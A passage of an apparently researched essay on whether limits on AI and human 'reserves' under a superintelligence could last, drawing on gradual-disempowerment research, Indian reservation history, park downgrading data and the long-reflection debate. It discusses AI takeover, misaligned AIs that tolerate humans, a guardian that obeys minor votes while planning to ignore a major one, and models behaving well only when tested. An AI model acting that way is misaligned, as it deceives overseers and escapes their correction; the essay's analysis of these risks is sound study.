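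Distance makes drift harder to correct. Light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so an AI that sent a copy of itself there would wait about five million years for a reply to any message. MacAskill thinks star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack. In that case, a hostile copy in another galaxy could not overrun a reserve on Earth, but the same defensive advantage would prevent anyone outside from rescuing the residents if the AI in our own Solar System drifted.

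The danger of people inside building a rival AI might shrink in a reserve, as they forgot how to do it. Under a Sysop the danger could grow, because the people being guarded would be getting more intelligent. If independent attempts continued, the arithmetic that Yudkowsky applied to a deck of cards would also apply to the guardian, which would have to stop every one of them because a single success would create a rival.

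Peaceful competition between AIs poses little danger to a reserve. If an AI spent a billionth of its resources on humans, a rival that spent nothing on them would have only about a billionth more to compete with, which would hardly ever decide a contest. War is more dangerous, because a losing AI might need Earth's matter at once, or its enemy might attack the reserve to hurt that AI.

An agreed ceiling is more vulnerable to outsiders, because a single state that trained a forbidden AI could gain a decisive lead. MacAskill suggests that AIs could enforce treaties. Each country would verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which could then last indefinitely. But the inspectors would have to understand how AIs work internally far better than anyone does today. The arrangement would also resemble a guardian AI more than an ordinary treaty, because the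 governments would have handed enforcement to AIs.

Keeping humans would take a shrinking share of an AI's resources as it spread through space, provided that the number of humans stayed about the same. But if the population grew by 1% a year, the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use would grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 years, to roughly a tenth of the power in all the sunlight that reaches Earth. After 2,000 years, they would use about 2,000 times as much power as all that sunlight provides. The AI would have to limit births long before then or give humans far more than it had planned.

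### When humans enforce the ceiling

An agreed ceiling lasts only while governments want it and can enforce it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken people's control over their governments without a sudden takeover, even if each AI does what its users ask.

They describe two ways in which people keep economies, cultures and states working in their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other, which is less obvious but may matter more, is that these systems need human workers. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

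If AI does the work, most of the money from it no longer goes to workers, and the state no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention. A government could redistribute the profits from AI, but people would then depend on the government for their income while it depended less on them.

This damage might come entirely from AIs below the technology ceiling. Suppose a treaty holds and nobody trains a superintelligence, but permitted AIs replace most of the hypothetical town's teachers, clerks and police. The town's taxes now come mainly from companies that own AIs. Those companies would profit from a higher ceiling and could pay for lobbying and advertising to get one. Officials who wanted to keep the ceiling would be backed by a population that could no longer threaten to strike. Any government that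 cheated on the treaty could also gain money and military power.

This process might raise or abolish the ceiling, or leave it in place while people lose control of everything under it. A limit low enough to prevent superintelligence could still allow AIs that make human workers unnecessary, so a government worried about disempowerment might want a lower limit than one worried only about a rogue AI. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

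Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and fight back. They may do so before the technology arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology creates options but people decide whether to take them.

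Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and states to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Their disagreement with Jedlička is therefore partly about timing. Jedlička is more convincing about the early years, when governments still need people to work and fight. The Sanders–Casar bill is the kind of reaction he expects. His examples from the history of weapons and the internet come from periods when governments did need people, so they are weaker evidence about a later period when governments might not.

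Resistance could undermine a ceiling as well as support it. Voters might demand one after an accident, then turn against it 20 years later if they came to believe it was delaying a cure for cancer.

### The record of Indian reservations

The history of Indian reservations in the United States is evidence of how long a stronger power keeps its promises to leave land to others. It also shows that a people can survive while the arrangement made for them changes almost completely.

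In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the US Supreme Court called Indian tribes "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States resembled "that of a ward to his guardian". A year later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, it ruled that the Cherokee had the right to govern themselves and that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The federal government still forced most of the Cherokee to move west in 1838, and thousands died.

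Treaties were not much safer. In 1867 the United States promised the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache that it would take no more of their shared reservation unless three quarters of the adult men agreed. Congress later opened the land to settlers without valid consent, and the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe. It also said courts should presume that Congress had acted in good faith.

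The largest losses came from a policy that many supporters saw as help. The General Allotment Act of 1887 divided land that tribes held in common into private plots, often of 160 acres for the head of a family. Reformers hoped this would turn Indians into independent farmers. The government sold much of the remaining "surplus" land to settlers, and many families later sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. That is about 2.2% a year, a rate that would halve a reserve every 31 years.

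Policy then reversed more than once. In the 1950s Congress began ending federal recognition of tribes. It did so for more than 100 before changing course and restoring recognition to many. Courts also provided some remedies. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the government's seizure of the Black Hills, but the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation, which includes most of Tulsa. Private owners kept their land, but the ruling changed which governments could prosecute many crimes there. Two years later the Court gave Oklahoma back some of its power to prosecute.

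Native Americans outlasted all of these policies. Their population had fallen to roughly 250,000 by 1900, but in the 2020 census 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race. Part of the increase comes from changes in how people describe themselves. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, thanks to modern tools and stronger links between tribes, but remain marginal in the countries around them. They think human culture might end up in a similar position beside AI.

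This history shows that a written promise is weak protection when the stronger side interprets it, enforces it and can repeal it, as would be the case for a reserve under an AI. It also shows that the stronger side can take land while believing it is being kind.

The rate of loss is a poor guide, however, because millions of settlers wanted the land to live on, whereas an AI that could reach other stars would have much less need for any particular piece of land. The recoveries are a poor guide too, because they depended on judges, voters and campaigners within the stronger society who could disagree with its past decisions. An AI with fixed goals might never break its promise, but if it did, there might be no court where people could sue it.

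### How long parks last

Governments usually intend protected natural areas to be permanent, but they sometimes weaken or remove the protection. Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, found 3,749 legal cutbacks in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments relaxed the rules in 2,705 cases, shrank the protected area in 698 and abolished it in 346. About 520,000 square kilometres lost protection completely. Among the cutbacks with a known cause, 62% were associated with industrial projects such as mines, dams and roads. Governments later reversed 24% of all cutbacks.

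Even if all of that land had lost protection since 2000, the loss would be only about 0.1% of the world's protected area a year. In *Dynamics in the global protected-area estate since 2004*, Lewis, MacSharry and colleagues got a much higher figure by comparing old versions of the world database of protected areas. An average of 1.1 million square kilometres disappeared from the database each year between 2004 and 2016, while the total grew from 22.1 million to 38.4 million. That is roughly 3.6% a year, and on average 79% of the area that disappeared was still missing in 2016.

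| Estimate | Yearly loss | Share left after 100 years | Share left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cutbacks, if all since 2000 | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| Removals from the database | 3.6% | 3% | Practically none |

The true rate of legal loss is probably somewhere between these estimates. Golden Kroner and colleagues undercounted because they could not find every legal document. Lewis and colleagues counted some areas that disappeared only because the records changed. The table also leaves out new parks. The database gained an average of 2.5 million square kilometres a year, but much of this was at sea, which does not help a forest that has lost its protection. *Inadequate compensation for lost or downgraded protected areas threatens global biodiversity*, from the National University of Singapore, describes research finding that replacement areas often fail to make up for what was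 lost. An AI that moved people from Earth to a habitat of equal size might likewise consider the exchange fair when the residents did not.

A limit that has held many times can still fail. The US Congress approved oil and gas development in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in 2017, after 114 unsuccessful proposals over 30 years. If each proposal had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 115 would pass would have been 69%. Residents of a reserve would face the same kind of risk if the AI reconsidered the reserve every year, but not if it had settled the question permanently.

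Some cutbacks are improvements. Of the 269 that Golden Kroner and colleagues found in the United States, 186 came from a 2016 rule that allowed Native American tribes to gather plants in national parks for traditional purposes.

Protection can also lapse without any change in the law. The University of Kent's *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation* reports that 28% of UK land counts as protected, but that a coalition of wildlife organisations found that less than 6% is effectively conserved and managed for nature. A neglected forest may recover, but people in a sealed habitat might not survive if the AI stopped repairing the air supply, even without deciding to abolish the habitat.

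Animals in a park, like people in a reserve, have no say in its future. But animals do not try to build weapons, so governments have no reason to fear what goes on inside a park. Governments are also confined to one planet, which is why they want minerals and roads. If an AI would shrink a reserve for similar reasons, the danger would be greatest before it could get what it needed from elsewhere in the Solar System.

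### North Sentinel Island

Protected areas are more likely to be cut back if they are large and near centres of population, according to research cited in *Predicted protected area downsizing impedes conservation progress across terrestrial ecoregions* (Kuempel, Chauvenet and colleagues, 2021). By that standard, North Sentinel, a forested island of about 60 square kilometres in the Bay of Bengal, should be fairly safe. Its inhabitants, who may number between 50 and 200, have repeatedly driven outsiders away.

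India has legally protected the island since 1956 and forbids boats to approach it. Officials visited with gifts for several decades but largely stopped in the 1990s. When the islanders killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who landed illegally in 2018, the police arrested people who had helped Chau get there and left the islanders alone.

This is the most encouraging historical case for reserves. India is far more powerful than the islanders and gains almost nothing from them, but its modest wish to leave them alone has been enough to protect them. The islanders did not have to negotiate a treaty or even know that India existed. Their isolation also protects them from diseases to which they may have no immunity.

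Other peoples in the region have fared worse than the Sentinelese. The Great Andamanese numbered in the thousands before the British settled their islands in 1858, and only about 50 remain. On Great Nicobar, farther south, the Indian government has approved a port, an airport and a new town on land that includes part of a tribal reserve. Great Nicobar is near one of the world's busiest shipping routes, while North Sentinel Island has no natural harbour. India may therefore be leaving North Sentinel alone partly because it has little to gain from the island.

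Seventy years is also a short record. An arrangement with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a 49% chance of lasting that long, and one with a 0.1% chance would have a 93% chance, so the island's survival is only weak evidence about which figure is closer to the true rate. The islanders can't harm anyone beyond the range of an arrow, so India can protect them without knowing what they do. An AI would probably watch a town that used to own 1,000 chips much more closely.

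## Could people later lift the limits, and what is lost if they cannot?

The people of North Sentinel have kept their island, but they could not get another, because they have nothing India needs and cannot make a threat India would take seriously. People under a guardian AI or in a reserve would be in much the same position if they wanted wider powers. Later generations might well want them, since a limit that made sense to their grandparents may seem pointless to them.

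### Why people would have little to bargain with

People usually get better terms from someone stronger by being useful or dangerous to them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* traces ordinary people's influence over governments to the same two things. If AIs did all the work, people's only leverage would be the danger they posed, and the most dangerous thing they could do to a superintelligence would be to build another one. But nearly all the arrangements would prevent them from doing so.

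Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model of conflict that shows why this matters. Two sides can fight over resources or divide them. Fighting destroys some of the resources, so there is normally a division that both sides prefer to war, as long as they roughly agree on who would win and trust each other to keep the deal.

Suppose people and the AIs are dividing something worth 100, people have a 30% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 20 to people and 60 to the AIs, so both sides do better with any deal that gives people between 20 and 40. If people's chance of winning later falls to 1%, war is worth 89 to the AIs, and they have no reason to leave people more than 11. They would gain by breaking an earlier promise to leave people 30. People who saw this coming might decide to fight while they still had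 a 30% chance of winning.

Goldstein applies the model only to AIs about as powerful as humanity. When one side is vastly stronger, it loses so little by fighting that the model no longer applies, much as it doesn't apply to people stepping on ant-hills.

Threatening to build a rival AI is also a very bad way to bargain. If the hypothetical town threatened to train one on its 1,000 chips unless the guardian reopened the physics laboratory, it would also endanger itself, because nobody could be sure what goals the rival would have. A guardian that gave in would encourage other towns to make the same threat. So even a kind guardian has good reason to take the chips away, and the town has good reason to let it. After that, the town can gain wider powers only if somebody keeps a promise or decides to be generous.

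| Route back | Who must keep the promise | What might compel a guardian built to accept correction | What might compel a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The ruling AI | Its training, or hardware that people control | Nothing |
| Binding vote | The ruling AI and whoever runs the vote | Its training, or hardware that people control | Nothing |
| Gradual trust | The ruling AI, which also judges the results | Its training, and tests agreed in advance | Nothing, though trusting people might save it some effort |
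| Bargaining | Both sides | Its training, or its need for something people supply | Its need for something people supply |
| Other AIs | The other AIs | Their power to resist it | Their power to resist it |
| Change of mind | Nobody, since there is no promise | New evidence or arguments | Nothing |

### Dates and votes

An expiry date ends the arrangement without anyone having to win an argument against it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to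 join. Members began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later.

The default matters most when opinion is evenly split. A 50–50 vote would end a technology ceiling that needs a two-thirds majority to renew, but preserve one that needs a two-thirds majority to repeal. Ending a ceiling by deadlock could be dangerous, because nobody would have decided that lifting it was safe.

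MacAskill also suggests measuring the term in computation instead of years, since AIs may fit a lot of history into a short time. A term that sounds long could then end quickly. A law set to last for 20 years' worth of computing at today's rate would expire in just under four years if the world's computing doubled every year.

Intelsat's members could refuse to sign the permanent agreements, but people under a guardian would need some other way to hold it to the date. The expiring chip licences that Aguirre proposed might help. If the guardian could run only on chips that needed a new licence from people every year, people could end its rule by letting the licences expire. This would stop working once the guardian could make its own chips in robot factories. People might also be afraid to let the licences expire if the guardian was their only protection against home-made plagues.

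A binding vote would let people lift the limits at any time, but someone would have to decide who can vote. Whoever builds a superintelligence will have to choose whose instructions it follows when its constitution is unclear or needs changing. Forethought considers the governing board of the project that builds it the most obvious choice. A dozen people might then be able to lift the limits, and everyone else could only petition them. A worldwide vote would be fairer, but a guardian with superhuman powers of persuasion could sway voters enough to decide most of the results, even if it obeyed every one.

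People could test whether the guardian would let them lift the limits by voting every few years to change a minor rule, or to switch it off for a day in one region. A refusal would be a clear warning, but compliance would be weaker evidence, because a guardian that planned to ignore a vote to lift the limits would have good reason to obey the smaller votes.

### Trust, trade and allies

A guardian could return powers gradually as people showed they could use them safely. Before letting them work on a dangerous technology, it might require 95% confidence that the yearly risk of a disaster was below one in 10,000. One town would need about 30,000 years without a disaster to show that, while 3,000 towns with similar, independent risks would need about ten.

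The towns' good record might show only that people behave well while a guardian is watching. AI developers face the same problem in reverse, because a model may behave well when it can tell that it is being tested. The guardian might also set an impossibly high standard. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are currently too flawed to build very powerful technologies. For example, they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realise how bad they are. Correcting these flaws would take a long time and might not succeed. A guardian that agreed with this could keep people waiting for ever without breaking its promise.

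Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about bargaining, even with an AI that gives human welfare no weight at all. The AI in his example wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. If people can punish theft, and would lose more by ignoring it than by punishing it, the AI does better to buy the zinc. Thompson then weakens the humans' position in three steps:

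- People cannot punish the AI but can move to the territory of a rival AI, so an AI that takes too much loses its producers.
- There is no rival to move to, but the AI is patient. It takes only part of what people make, because taking more would reduce what it could take later.
- The AI has no long-term stake in humanity. People threaten to produce only what they need to live on, so it has to pay in advance for anything more.

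The worst outcome could happen only if people could neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI were short-sighted.

The second step can be illustrated with a mine. If people produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year, the AI could take it all once and leave nobody able to mine any more, or it could take 40% every year. People might then work less and mine only 80 tonnes, which would give the AI 32 tonnes a year and put it ahead by the fourth year. But if its own robots could mine 500 tonnes a year from the same land, getting 32 tonnes from the miners would not be a reason to keep them. Thompson's argument works while the AI needs human output, and a superintelligence with mature technology probably would not need it.

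Rival AIs could help for longer, since they might be able to fight the ruler or expose its lies even when people had nothing to sell. But they would need their own reason to side with people, and might make a deal with the ruler instead. This help would not be available under a singleton, which would have no rivals.

The remaining possibility is that the ruling AI changes its mind. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that if AIs can prevent unintended changes in their values, even a slight concern for humanity will last indefinitely. Nesov offers this as a reason for hope, but the same stability would keep the concern slight. One reader thought the balance was very fragile, because AIs that valued humans a little less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them a little more would share power. People in a reserve could not safely hope for the AI's values to drift, because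 a change for the worse might kill them before a change for the better occurred.

### Correctable guardians and tolerant conquerors

AI researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. People would not need to threaten a corrigible guardian to make it give up power, because it would be built to obey a proper instruction to step down. Its designers could fail to make it corrigible, or somebody could seize control of the channel that carries the instructions, but people could work on both problems before the launch.

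A misaligned AI that tolerates people might treat them very well, but it has not promised to obey them. *How to Make the Future Better* describes an AI that cares about humanity to some degree, takes over without violence and leaves people a flourishing, sovereign society on Earth while it controls everything outside the Solar System. The residents could write whatever constitution they liked, but it would not bind the AI. They might find it hard to tell this AI from a corrigible guardian until they asked it to let them have Mars.

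People would therefore have to do most of their bargaining before any AI had overwhelming power. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario where countries such as the United States and China agree to share future resources before either knows which of them would dominate. Both have a reason to sign, because when the resources are enormous, a guaranteed 80% of them is much better than an 80% chance of getting them all.

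Something similar might work with AIs. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview with him, AIs pick up some risk aversion from human writing. An AI like that might prefer a modest, guaranteed reward to a gamble on taking over the world. But it would have to believe the offer, and developers often test models with fake ones. The summary mentions that dedicated nonprofits and "honesty strings", phrases that companies would commit never to use deceptively, could help make the deals credible to the AI. These ideas do much less to assure people that the AI would keep its side of the bargain once it was strong enough to break it.

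### What permanence costs

If the limits last forever, humanity loses almost everything it could have reached. Nesov estimates that 4 billion galaxies are reachable, so a reserve with a billionth of them would have four. People could live extremely well there, but they would never be the equals of the AIs in charge.

Nesov thinks people who want to build AI quickly are using the wrong timescale. Humanity could wait, perhaps for 1,000 years, and build a superintelligence once it knew how to keep control of the result. If the expansion of the universe puts one more galaxy out of reach every three years, a 1,000-year wait would lose about 330 of the 4 billion now within reach. Counted in galaxies alone, the wait would be worthwhile if it raised humanity's chance of keeping the rest by more than about one in 12 million.

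The wait would have to be safe. Nesov replies that nearly all the risks of extinction over such a period come from human activity, and that a world able to enforce a long pause on AI could probably control the other risks too. The second claim is doubtful because a laboratory that makes a dangerous virus could be small and use ordinary equipment, whereas inspectors can, for now, find a data centre by its size and chips.

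The opposing view is that a secure, good life on Earth is most of what matters to people now alive. *Viatopia and Buy-In* observes that most people are "satisficers", who are content once they have met their main needs. On this view, a woman with a healthy family and an interesting job has not suffered a catastrophe if she can never own a galaxy.

Satisficers have to hold that beyond some point more resources add almost nothing, which is a stronger claim than that each extra dollar is worth less than the last. If every doubling of a person's energy supply improved life by the same amount, people limited to an equal share of the Sun's output would still miss most of the possible improvement. Reaching that share from today's average takes about 44 doublings, and going from there to an equal share of 4 billion galaxies takes another 68. The satisficers' claim seems right for people as they are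 now, but it is less obvious for the minds they or their descendants might become, which Nesov counts as part of humanity's future.

Nesov accepts that the remaining arguments for speed are mostly about the health and lifespan of people alive today. He doubts that many people take these arguments seriously, because so few sign up for cryonics, which preserves the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. But people may decline because they think it won't work. One reader gave that reason and also doubted that anyone would keep the freezers running through a period of upheaval.

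Someone who cared only about their own expected lifespan could favour rushing to build powerful AI even if it would probably kill them. A 5% chance of 1,000 years in a comfortable reserve and a 95% chance of immediate death averages 50 years of life, which is more than the 40 years they might expect under a pause. Few people would accept that gamble for themselves, and fewer for their children. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to drinking poison because a doctor might devise a miracle cure that merely leaves you paralysed. They think an AI would very probably kill everyone, so they see concern for people now alive as a reason to stop.

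### The long reflection

Some philosophers want humanity to pause on purpose. *What is existential security?* describes the three phases that Toby Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity first makes the risk of existential catastrophe low and keeps it low. It then spends a long time working out what is worth doing, a period Ord and MacAskill call the long reflection, and only afterwards tries to achieve its potential. During the reflection, people would avoid irreversible steps such as settling other stars.

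The main argument for the long reflection is that people have often been confident and wrong about morality. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill gave the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but thought slavery was justified. MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years about what is valuable. If the future lasts a billion years, that is like spending seven hours of an 80-year life choosing a career. He thought it would be reckless to tell a very intelligent AI to work out what was right and then do it. In his view, AIs should supply arguments and people should make the judgements, at least until people had very gradually handed over decisions.

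The economist Robin Hanson (2021) attacked the idea in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argued that irreversible change can come from a few dramatic decisions, but also from millions of small ones about where to live, what to buy and whom to admire. Within a few decades, these small decisions can add up to something that people could undo only with enormous difficulty. A world government that prevented this for centuries would have to be far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics.

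Hanson also thought the halt might never end. People would grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and if ending the halt required a strong consensus, a small group could block the change. For example, if ten blocs all had to agree, and each independently had an 80% chance of doing so, the chance of ending the halt would be 11%. With 50 blocs, it would be about one in 70,000.

Defenders of the long reflection replied that it could allow changes that were merely hard to reverse and ban only irreversible ones. Hanson answered that reversibility is a matter of how difficult a change is to undo, and that short of total extinction it isn't clear that any choice is strictly irreversible. That is a good answer to a general rule, but governments could impose a halt without one by forbidding a short list of acts, such as building a superintelligence or launching ships to other stars,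 and leaving fashion and family life alone. Ord wanted only the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints. With a short list, however, values would go on drifting during the reflection, which is part of what Hanson said its supporters would have to prevent.

Others replied that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction or a future in which competition had removed most of what people value. Hanson agrees about extinction, but he would prefer the world of his book *The Age of Em* to an endless reflection. In that world, copies of human minds do most of the work under fierce competition. So part of the disagreement is about values.

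A halt might also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world do badly in war, trade and engineering, and that without this pressure popular ideas would win more often than true ones. It adds that in an economy that did not grow, one group could gain only at another's expense, and groups would use moral arguments to take from each other. The essay recommends reflecting while the economy grows and people settle space. Competition is a poor way to learn morality, however, because it rewarded slave traders for centuries as well as people with accurate beliefs about ships and cannon.

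Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, doubted that being able to decide later is as valuable as people think. If careful, open-minded people control the future, they will probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. The danger is that events pass a point of no return before such people are in charge, and planning what they should do next does not prevent that.

### A way station

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a society that may not know what the best possible future would be but is heading for something close to it. Just as a teenager who does not know what to do in life can still get a good education, a society might seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, ways of avoiding war and very low risks of catastrophe. It would also keep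 many futures possible and arrange its debates so that better arguments tend to win.

A viatopia avoids much of Hanson's objection because it can keep changing. A comfortable reserve would leave fewer options open. Its residents might have abundance, peace, good health and excellent debates, but if they decided after 500 years that they should settle the galaxy, they couldn't, because others would already own it.

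MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures, which is hard to achieve without locking something in. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* doubts that anyone can predict which commitments will keep the future open. For example, a space treaty signed now might get in the way of a better one that a superintelligence could have helped write.

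A renewal clause would partly solve this, since governments could replace the treaty after 20 years. But if they let a ban on leaving the Solar System lapse, even briefly, restoring it might not help, because nobody could overtake a probe that had already left at close to the speed of light.
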